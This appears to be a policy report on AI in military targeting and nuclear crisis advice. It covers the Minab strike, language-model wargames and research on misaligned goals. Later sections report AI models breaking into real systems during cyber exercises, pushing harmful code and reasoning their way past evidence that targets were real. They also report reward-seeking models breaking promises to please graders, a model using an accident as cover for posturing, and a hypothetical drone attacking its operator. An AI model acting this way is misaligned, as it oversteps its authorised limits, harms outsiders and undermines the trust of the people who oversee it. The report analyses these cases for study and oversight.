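Military investigators were less ready to rule out software. They were examining whether AI models or "data crunching programs" were to blame, according to the New York Times, as quoted by Futurism, though officials had said this was unlikely, according to Just Security. In September, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made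 the final decision. Hardly anyone disputes that, but it does not establish what information that person had.

Albergotti's and Bloomberg's accounts may be compatible. Maven can recommend a site in two ways. It could introduce a new error by misidentifying a school as a military building from images or intercepted signals. Or it could repeat an old error by ranking a site that the DIA has already labelled as military and matching it with a missile. The age of the label strongly suggests the second. If so, human analysts made the original mistake, as Semafor's sources say, and Maven then recommended the site, as Bloomberg reported.

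Software can make an error more dangerous even if it only passes it on. Maven would not have raised the error rate, but it would have increased the number of recommendations and perhaps reduced the share of errors that people caught. Just Security warns that software may have "laundered" the old label, giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence. An officer who might hesitate over a ten-year-old date on a paper file may not think about the date when the building appears on a current map beside a ranking and a suggested weapon.

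Investigators could test this with Maven's records, which should show where the school's label came from, whether the display included the date of the last check, and whether the ranking moved the compound onto the first day's list. The remedy depends on the answers. If Maven misread an image, its developers need to fix or withdraw that function. If it repeated a bad entry, even a perfect image classifier would not have helped, and the military needs to correct its database and connect it to the analysts' notes. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

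### The same strike without Maven

A similar error had already happened without machine learning. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases used to check targets did not have the embassy's correct location, although it had moved there in 1996. He also said that an intelligence officer had raised doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. The wrong record, the reviews that relied on it and the doubts that failed to stop the strike all resemble what reporters have described in Minab.

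Most of the failures in Minab would therefore probably have occurred without Maven.

| Failure | Would it have remained without Maven? |
|---|---|
| The DIA's label was out of date | Yes, because it was wrong by 2016, before the US military began using Maven |
| Analysts missed the changes in satellite images | Probably, since people were responsible for this check |
| A note about the school was in an unconnected system | Yes |
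| Reviewers and lawyers relied on the same entry | Yes |
| Officials ignored alerts about old data | Unclear, because a process without such a platform might have produced no alerts |
| More than 1,000 targets competed for attention in a day | Probably not on this scale |

Only the last of these failures depends heavily on Maven. At the pre-Maven rate of about 100 targets a day, commanders might have left the Minab compound for later. They might also have struck it early, since a naval base so close to the Strait of Hormuz could have had a high priority. US forces opened both of their wars against Iraq with prepared lists of fixed targets and large salvos of cruise missiles, so they could have attacked the compound in the first wave using older methods.

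A slower campaign could have saved the pupils even if nobody had corrected the label. They were in class because the war had just begun, and some of their parents were already on their way to fetch them. If the missiles had hit a day later, the school would probably have been almost empty.

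## Do AI models treat escalation and risk as people do?

The officers who chose the Minab compound were working in a war their leaders had already decided to fight. In a crisis between nuclear powers, leaders must decide whether to escalate (raise the intensity, scope or type of force), and that decision depends heavily on guessing what the other side will do next. Leaders sometimes hold back because they fear catastrophe, doubt a warning or notice that the opponent wants a way out. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now help prepare the advice leaders receive. Kenneth Payne of King's College London says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but adds that models already advise human strategists.

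### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning bunker when the satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether it was real, and he reported a false alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had been far from certain. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

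Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them, so nobody can be sure he prevented a war. But he did reject a machine's output under great pressure, mainly by asking what a real attack would look like.

But less than four weeks earlier, on 1 September, other Soviet officers had ordered a fighter to shoot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace. All 269 people on board died. People also showed both restraint and willingness to escalate during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy answered the more conciliatory of two letters from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and they reached a settlement. But Kennedy's military chiefs had recommended air strikes, and Fidel Castro had urged Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded Cuba.

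People also escalate in wargames. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 US wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The result shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

### Risk attitude

Risk attitude is how a decision-maker weighs a likely gain against a less likely disaster. Suppose a first strike has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 80. Its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = +1, so a risk-neutral agent, which considers only the average, strikes. A commander who accepts the same odds and outcomes but gives the disaster twice the weight gets 9 − 16 = −7 and refrains.

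A small disagreement about the facts would have the same effect. If the chance of catastrophe is 12% instead of 10%, the expected value falls to −0.8 and the risk-neutral agent refrains too. Doubt like Petrov's can therefore restrain someone who has no special fear of disaster, and an adviser who slightly understates the danger can offset a fair amount of caution.

The decision to strike also depends on the alternative. If holding back means a certain loss of 10, the cautious commander compares −7 with −10 and strikes. An observer might think the commander has become reckless, although the commander's attitude to risk has not changed.

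People often become more willing to gamble when they face a loss, a pattern the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in prospect theory. Payne's *An Analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that language models often follow the same pattern, and that the wording of a choice influenced them more in military scenarios than in civilian ones. This suggests that models have absorbed some human attitudes to risk from human writing, including the willingness to gamble that makes a losing side dangerous.

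### The early wargames

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, described a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia in which autonomous systems were widespread. RAND concluded that the speed of these systems could cause unintended escalation, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals meant to calm a crisis. But people played the game, so the results reflect how experts expected machines to behave rather than how machines actually behave.

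In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models run invented nations. All five escalated in some form, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with people in the same simulated US-China crisis. The 214 human players had academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds and worked in 48 teams. They had to limit damage to a US carrier group, avoid further escalation and set rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed considerably with details of the scenario. This is still some of the best evidence on whether human advisers would behave differently from models, but the game offered no nuclear options and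 the models tested are now old.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against each other: Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

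Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Both sides moved at the same time. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, while 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

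Payne reports that at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning a strike on a military target, in 95% of games. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached or exceeded a given level. Games a model played against itself count twice.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
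| Threat to attack cities with nuclear weapons | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The 95% figure may overstate how often a model fired a nuclear weapon. Payne ranked actions on an escalation ladder and counted everything from tactical use upwards, but two of the rungs above tactical use are threats. A model that threatened the enemy's cities without firing anything would therefore count as having crossed the tactical threshold.

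The figures for all-out war need a similar correction because Payne's rules included accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident replaced a less extreme choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

Eight of the 30 options involved some retreat or gesture of restraint, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action they took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of their choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25% of the time.

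The three models differed in whether they overestimated or underestimated their opponents' restraint. Gemini tended to forecast more aggression than its opponents showed, which fits RAND's expectation. GPT-5.2 did the opposite, repeatedly predicting restraint from opponents who were about to escalate. Claude's forecasts had almost no overall bias.

Only the side that had an accident knew it was unintended, so the accidents also tested whether that side would admit a mistake. Payne quotes Claude reasoning that its own accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing, and he saw this pattern in several games. Kennedy, by contrast, told Khrushchev that he regretted it when a US spy plane strayed over Soviet territory at the height of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

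### What the rules rewarded

Payne's scoring penalized restraint. Each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful its action was, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Threats against cities counted at full value only after one side had crossed the nuclear threshold. Fighting reduced both sides' forces, but the scoring deducted nothing for civilian deaths.

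In the invented choice, this is like cutting the loss from 80 to 5. The strike is then worth 8.5 to the risk-neutral agent and 8 to the commander who counts the loss double, so both attack. A game with no large penalty for catastrophe cannot measure how much a player fears it. The models did not see the numbers behind each action, but they could see how control of territory shifted.

The scoring may also help explain why no model conceded, because a concession would have lost more ground than standing still. Payne suggests that training may have taught models to escalate but not to give way, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Testing these explanations would require a version of the game in which a well-timed concession could win.

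The prompts also encouraged escalation. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the instructions included a warning that the enemy was about to launch and the sentence "Success requires decisive nuclear action". A player who believed this had little reason to wait. Petrov could check his warning against the radar and what he knew about war plans, but the models had no second source. The scenario therefore shows what models do when they accept a warning, but provides very little evidence about whether they would doubt a false one.

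Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Against other models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its median peak escalation rose from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to somewhere between a threat against cities and a final nuclear warning. Payne suggests that safety training gave the model a high threshold for escalation, which time pressure could overcome. But a deadline turns waiting into certain defeat, like the certain loss of 10 in the invented choice, so the model's behavior could change this way even if its attitude to risk did not. The deadlines also came with different stories about what was at stake, and Payne acknowledges he cannot fully separate the two effects.

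Differences between the models are harder to attribute to the rules. In one scenario about alliances, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude and Gemini played the same scenario, it escalated to a threat against cities within 16 turns.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, tried a game with fewer instructions. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, set their own aims and wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

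This suggests that the objective caused the escalation, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot rule out a tendency in the models themselves. They quote another explanation from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who suspect that training texts contain far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. Even if the objective was the cause, the finding is only partly reassuring. Military staffs plan towards a commander's objective, so a model that avoids escalation only when it has no objective would seldom avoid it in a headquarters.

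### One answer or a whole game

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Payne. The researchers asked eight models to advise states in 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists. The 76 scenarios about escalation offered five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording, asked each question five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers.

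Much of the gap arises because the two studies count different things. Payne's 95% is a share of whole games, which averaged about 31 choices by the two sides combined, while the benchmark counts individual answers. Its highest rate of nuclear use for any model was 1.9%. If each of 31 choices independently carried that risk, about 45% of games would include a nuclear strike. Payne's players also faced escalating opponents, and his threshold includes some threats.

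A low rate per answer is therefore less reassuring if a headquarters consults the model throughout a crisis. The models also recommended nuclear threats much more often than nuclear use, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest such threats so readily could help make them seem normal.

### How stable are the answers?

The models often gave different advice when asked the same question again. The advice was the same in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

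Unstable advice gives power to whoever operates the software, because they can choose which answer to report. If a model has a 20% chance of recommending a nuclear threat in each run, an officer who runs the prompt five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one such answer, and could put only that answer in the file. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists "decision laundering" among the dangers of wargames run with language models, and argues that no such game should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit.

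Small changes to a prompt can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told models that their leaders expected them to win a contest in which only their own side had nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory and carried no risk of retaliation. Touchent presented this as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. For four of the nine models, the table shows the share of 30 runs in which the model launched, with an English prompt and with a Japanese one.

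| Model | Losing without a launch | Evenly matched | Winning anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

These rates are weak evidence about risk attitude, because the launch carried no risk. They measure how often a model destroys a defenceless country for a gain or, in the last column, for no gain. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics, so any restraint had to come from the model. When Sonnet was winning and reasoned in English, it launched in one of the 13 runs in which it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 in which it did not. Touchent cautions that this does not prove the moral language caused the restraint.

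The restraint also changed with the language Sonnet was told to use for its analysis, which no responsible officer would expect to decide whether a staff paper recommends a nuclear strike. When Touchent added an instruction to write out all the analysis in English, Sonnet's launch rate in the winning position rose from 40% to 93%. An instruction to reason in Japanese, added to the same English prompt, brought it down to 37%.

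Models' advice also depends on which country they are advising. In the benchmark, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because states have different nuclear doctrines. The earlier *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), which tested mostly non-nuclear choices, found almost the reverse. Models most often advised not using force, but when the only options were to use force or not, some recommended it to the United States and Britain more than half the time. A model's caution about nuclear weapons therefore doesn't reliably predict its caution about air strikes.

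Newer models have not obviously solved this problem. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) informally tested whether models would launch a strike that saved 1,000 of their own country's civilians but killed 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Iranian. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The samples are small and come from a blog, but a difference of 27 runs is too large to be chance. The difference also matters for proportionality, which gives civilians' lives equal weight regardless of nationality.

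### Compared with whom?

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios as their models, so their results cannot show that models are more willing to use nuclear weapons than people are. Payne contrasts his models with the record since 1945, in which no leader has used a nuclear weapon in war, but leaders in real crises risked their own cities, unlike players in a game. League and Dawson also note that wargames push players towards action in a way that real crises do not.

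Ordinary people can sound ruthless when nothing is at stake. In a survey experiment published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran. A majority preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to a ground war expected to kill 20,000 US soldiers. If a model's answers resemble those of survey respondents, it may be reproducing human attitudes fairly well, but it may still lack whatever makes a leader hesitate when the decision is real. Payne raises the possibility that the taboo on nuclear weapons rests partly on fear, which would not carry over to a system with nothing to lose. He adds that the taboo may be weaker than it looks, because we can only observe crises that ended without nuclear war.

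A better test of risk attitude would vary the odds and the losses separately and see when the advice changes. *The Prompt War* (2025) took this approach, giving each model the same account of a possible military intervention while varying seven factors, including the probability of victory and the number of military casualties. It argues that long games between models are too complex to isolate what drives a decision. Researchers could give the same short scenarios to officers and estimate how heavily officers and models each weigh a catastrophe.

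### People who decide with a model's advice

Games between models leave out the person who makes the decision under shared authority. Panda and Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, argue that these games offer little insight into nuclear conflicts that people control. A hawkish adviser might have little effect on a cautious leader, and an adviser that is more hawkish than average can still persuade some leaders not to use force.

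Suppose leaders would threaten nuclear force in 10% of crises without advice, and a model recommends a threat in 20%, independently of what the leader would do. When the two disagree, the leader follows the model one time in five. The advice then adds threats in 3.6% of all crises (90% × 20% × 20%) and prevents them in 1.6% (10% × 80% × 20%), so the overall rate rises from 10% to 12%. If leaders instead followed advice against a threat three times in five, and advice for one still one time in five, the rate would fall to 8.8%. The result depends on how people use the advice, which tests of the model alone cannot measure.

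Several experiments bear on this question but do not answer it. In November 2025, the US-based National Security Institute had NATO defence attachés play against an AI-run Russia in an Arctic crisis, but its report, *Playing the Adversary* (2026), explains that the aim was to test the AI as an opponent. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games in 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The games varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, not the advice they received. The West Point cadets did receive advice, but they were identifying aircraft rather than deciding whether to start a war.

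*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment on advice about a non-military choice with real consequences. People decided how much money to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity, and discussed the choice with either a language model or another person. The models wrote about eight times as much as the human advisers and were more likely to suggest a specific amount, but neither kind of adviser changed what people gave. This counts against the fear that a persuasive machine can easily push a leader into war, though a donation is a poor stand-in for a crisis in which the leader has minutes and little information.

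In the same experiment, the models affirmed the person's choice in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. A leader inclined to strike may need someone to object, but may stop looking for objections once a well-informed adviser agrees. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) make the related argument that AI could amplify human blind spots and flood leaders with information during a crisis.

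Developers can change how escalatory a model's advice is. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrated two simple ways to do this, and argued that the advice should match the user's needs, since some escalation is desirable. That is reasonable, because a state that never responds to an attack may invite another. But somebody has to choose the setting before the crisis, and a leader who reads the advice may not know which setting that person chose.

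*Managing Escalation* also recommends putting human decision-makers into these simulations at critical moments. A useful experiment would give officers the same crisis with no adviser, a human adviser or an AI model, and compare how far they escalate. It should include a false alarm like Petrov's. Some officers would see only a summary reporting a missile attack with high confidence, while others would also learn that satellites had detected only five missiles and radar had detected none.

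## Could a military AI system pursue goals its commanders did not intend?

In League and Dawson's border dispute, nuclear strikes began only after the researchers gave one side an objective. A trained system can also end up with an objective that nobody gave it. Researchers call this a misaligned goal, meaning one that the system pursues in practice but that differs from what its designers or users intended.

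A system can pursue a goal in this sense without consciousness or malice. A thermostat pursues a temperature of 20 degrees by switching the heating on and off. A program that ranks targets pursues a high score if it puts forward whichever targets score well and would put forward different ones if the scoring changed.

### How a stand-in replaces the goal

Developers cannot train software directly on "useful and lawful strikes", so they use something they can count, such as whether a missile destroyed its target, whether analysts agreed with the software's label, or whether an officer approved a target it nominated. Training then adjusts the software to improve that measure, even if the measure poorly matches what the commander wanted.

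An AI system can learn a substitute for the intended goal even when its training rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing program whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. It learned to run to the right instead, which had worked as well in training because the coin was always at that end. Another program, meant to detect pneumonia, learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Software that looks for armoured vehicles could similarly learn to look for the earth banks they park beside, and then identify a tractor parked there as an armoured vehicle.

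Restraint is especially hard to measure. A drone can film a burning missile launcher within seconds, but civilian deaths come to light slowly or never. US Africa Command has admitted hardly any civilian casualties in Somalia, so a program trained on its records would learn that strikes there almost never harm civilians. When a commander calls off a strike, there is no record of the people it would have killed, so developers have nothing to reward. The law also doesn't specify how many lives a given military advantage is worth, so whoever writes the scoring rule has to decide.

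Some restraints are prohibitions, but a program that scores targets can easily treat them as penalties. If it merely deducts points for hitting a working hospital, it will recommend hitting one whenever the military value is high enough. Programmers can avoid this by writing a rule that removes protected hospitals from the target list, but the rule works only for hospitals that someone has entered in the database.

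### A ranking with one number missing

Suppose a program ranks targets by the formula score = military value − weight × expected civilian harm. Target A has a military value of 10 and an expected harm of 6, while target B has a value of 7 and an expected harm of 1. If harm is measured in deaths, a weight of 1 means planners would give up one point of military value to prevent one expected civilian death.

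| | Score of A | Score of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0 | 10 | 7 | A |
| Weight 1 | 4 | 6 | B |
| Weight 1, A's harm recorded as zero | 10 | 6 | A |
| Weight 5, A's harm recorded as zero | 10 | 2 | A |

With correct data, the lead changes at a weight of 0.6. Choosing the weight is a policy decision that officers and lawyers can argue about. In the last two rows, A leads because no one recorded the people living next to it and the program treated the missing number as zero, not because anyone decided A should lead. A commander who raised the weight to protect civilians would only push B further below A.

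The same error does more damage when a program selects from a long list. Imagine 1,000 candidate targets of equal military value. The records correctly show three expected deaths for each of 900 targets and none for another 80. The records also show none for the remaining 20, but striking each of those would kill six people. If planners ignored harm and picked 100 targets at random, they would pick about two of those 20, and the strikes would kill about 282 people. If the program gave any positive weight to avoiding deaths, it would pick the 80 harmless targets and all 20 of the wrongly recorded ones.

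Weighing harm would then cut expected deaths from 282 to 120. But wrong records would make up 20% of the list, compared with 2% of the candidates, and all the remaining deaths would come from strikes whose files predicted none. A reviewer who relied on the files would have no reason to question those strikes.

Designers can reduce this problem by having the system treat missing data as unknown and send those targets to an analyst. This works only if the database has a visible gap. The entry for the school in Minab had no such gap because it listed the building, without qualification, as part of a naval base.

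### The argument and its weak points

The case that shared authority can serve a goal no commander chose rests on four claims:

1. Training or scoring gives the system a stand-in for what commanders want.
2. The stand-in omits some restraint.
3. Commanders see only the options that the system has selected with that stand-in.
4. Their approval does not restore the restraint that the stand-in omitted.

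Much targeting software has no goal. A program that labels vehicles in images isn't trying to bring anything about, and a hand-written formula does exactly what its author wrote. But the invented ranking went wrong without any training. If a headquarters works its way down the list, it pursues the formula's objective, whether or not anything inside the software resembles a goal. The stronger worry, that a system might act over many steps to get what it scores highly, applies mainly to agents, programs that take actions by themselves.

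Designers can add a missing restraint, but only if they have thought of it and can measure it. People also rely on poor proxies for their goals. In Vietnam, US commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead, which encouraged units to inflate the figures and to count civilians as fighters. In Gaza, an officer added people to a tracking system because the number of attacks had fallen. A formula with an explicit penalty for civilian deaths might be more restrained than an organisation that rewards volume, and lawyers could at least read it.

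Commanders can add targets to the software's list or ask what it ranked lower. They can realistically do this with ten targets a day, but much less so with a thousand. Analysts also filtered targets before software did, though different analysts overlook different things.

Human approval restores a missing restraint when the reviewer has information that did not come through the software and enough time to use it. For example, a commander who knows from a patrol that families live beside a target can remove it from the target list, whatever score the software gave it.

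If developers retrain targeting software on which nominations officers accepted, they reward it for winning approval. Files that leave out awkward details would probably be approved more often than complete ones, so training would favour leaving those details out, even if nobody programmed the software to deceive. Højmark and colleagues warn more generally that a model trained to satisfy a flawed judge will produce what looks correct rather than what is correct. Armed forces have not disclosed whether they retrain targeting software this way.

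### A simulated pilot and an imaginary drone

The best-known military example comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held in August 2020. A program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The program, trained by reinforcement learning over billions of simulated engagements, often flew straight at its opponent to fire its gun, a manoeuvre that US Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide.

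The program's flying in the simulator is evidence that a trained agent will take risks that its training does not penalise. A near miss in a simulator harms no one. It is less clear that the program had a misaligned goal, because its developers wanted to win a simulated contest and it won. Its flying would have become a problem only if someone had put the same program in a real aircraft. The simulator also gave it the opponent's exact position, which helped it aim at close range.

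Later tests suggest that engineers can add a restraint of this kind. In 2023, AI programs flew dogfights in the X-62A, a modified F-16, against a piloted F-16. The developers had extensively changed the flight software between test flights, and the safety pilots on board did not have to take over during the dogfights. However, the distance between two aircraft is easy to measure and put into a score, unlike the number of people in a basement.

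The "rogue drone" story of 2023 is much weaker evidence. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. In his account, the drone killed its operator when the operator refused permission for some strikes. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets reported this as a simulation, but the Air Force denied running one. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

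A thought experiment can show that a scoring rule would reward a terrible action, but not that training would produce it. To attack its operator, the drone would have had to learn that the operator existed, that the operator's refusals lowered its score and that it could prevent them. The imagined designers also made the strange choice to award points for strikes the operator had forbidden. Awarding points only for approved strikes would have removed the reason to attack the operator, but it would also have rewarded anything that made approval more likely, including a misleading report. In decision-support software, a misleading report is a less dramatic danger than an attack on the operator, but a more plausible one.

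### General models that attacked real systems

In 2026, several general-purpose AI models went beyond their instructions in real computer systems. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models. Each model was trying to find a hidden piece of data in a cybersecurity exercise. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into outside systems.

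In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, the model Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed. Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers reran parts of that incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

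Anthropic identified two faults. One was recklessness, as the models kept trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning, as they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that their surroundings were simulated. It changed its view after further experiments, in which clearer signs of a real network barely affected what Mythos 5 did and only unambiguous evidence made it stop.

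The investigation also counts against the most frightening interpretation, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. The models pursued the task they were given, but without the limits that the people who wrote it had assumed would apply.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026. Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into software that a real person maintained and created fake accounts to push for its acceptance. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under deliberately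 permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. Just before the attack, they added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more often the model answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When they let it continue its task instead, it still attacked in all 25 runs with 16 additions. Adding a section with an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to three runs in 25.

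An explicit prohibition worked much better than facts that should have led the model to the same conclusion. Failing three times in 25 would still be alarming in a system that helps direct weapons, though the sample is small.

Järviniemi and colleagues attribute the attacks to a form of "motivated reasoning" in favour of finishing the task. They catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and every one supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Confusion alone would probably have produced errors in both directions. The researchers suspect that training rewarded task completion too strongly, but they had little information about how the developers trained the models.

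Both investigations then tested several Claude models in other simulated exercises.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Took at least one severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 did worst in both tests, but the rates for Opus 5 differ between the tests by a factor of about 30. The tests counted different actions, and Anthropic's automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour, so neither column predicts how often these models would cause harm in normal use. The newer models were also more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the models had improved or only behaved better because of that suspicion.

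The problem affects more than one developer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code in 32% of the UK runs, although in its reasoning it usually described the results it saw as fabricated. OpenAI's models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes that intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

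### Training that favours the grader

The incidents suggest that training can favour completing a task over respecting its limits, but they do not isolate the cause. Højmark and colleagues directly tested one possible stand-in, the judgement of the grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs). They call a model a reward-seeker to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a well-aligned model behave identically.

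To tell them apart, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose whether to break a promise to a supervisor to complete a coding task.

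The earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the later version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The later version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so its honesty in the second condition seems to have depended on the belief that honesty would score well.

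This is the strongest evidence that training can produce a stand-in goal, because the two copies differed only in the documents they had learned from. But the models developers release normally do have safety training. The effect also failed to appear when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This shows that reinforcement learning does not always make a model a reward-seeker, though one failed replication on a different model does not refute the o3 result. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which might eventually explain such differences.

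Reward-seeking would be a particular problem for armed forces because they decide whether to accept a system largely by testing it. A model that can predict what the testers will reward may pass every test, including tests of restraint. Nobody scores it the same way in combat, and Højmark and colleagues argue that its behaviour would then no longer be tied to what the developers intended.

### What carries over to military systems

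Much of this does not apply to the targeting software that armies use most. A program that only detects vehicles in video has no concept of a grader and takes no actions. The models in Anthropic's four incidents worked alone for 10 to 34 hours with tools that let them act on other computers, whereas a decision-support system may just return a ranked list. The models had also been told to break into something, in exercises that sometimes had no permitted solution. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that they have no evidence about situations outside cybersecurity challenges, although Anthropic found models trying to get past the limits of their test environment in ordinary programming tasks.

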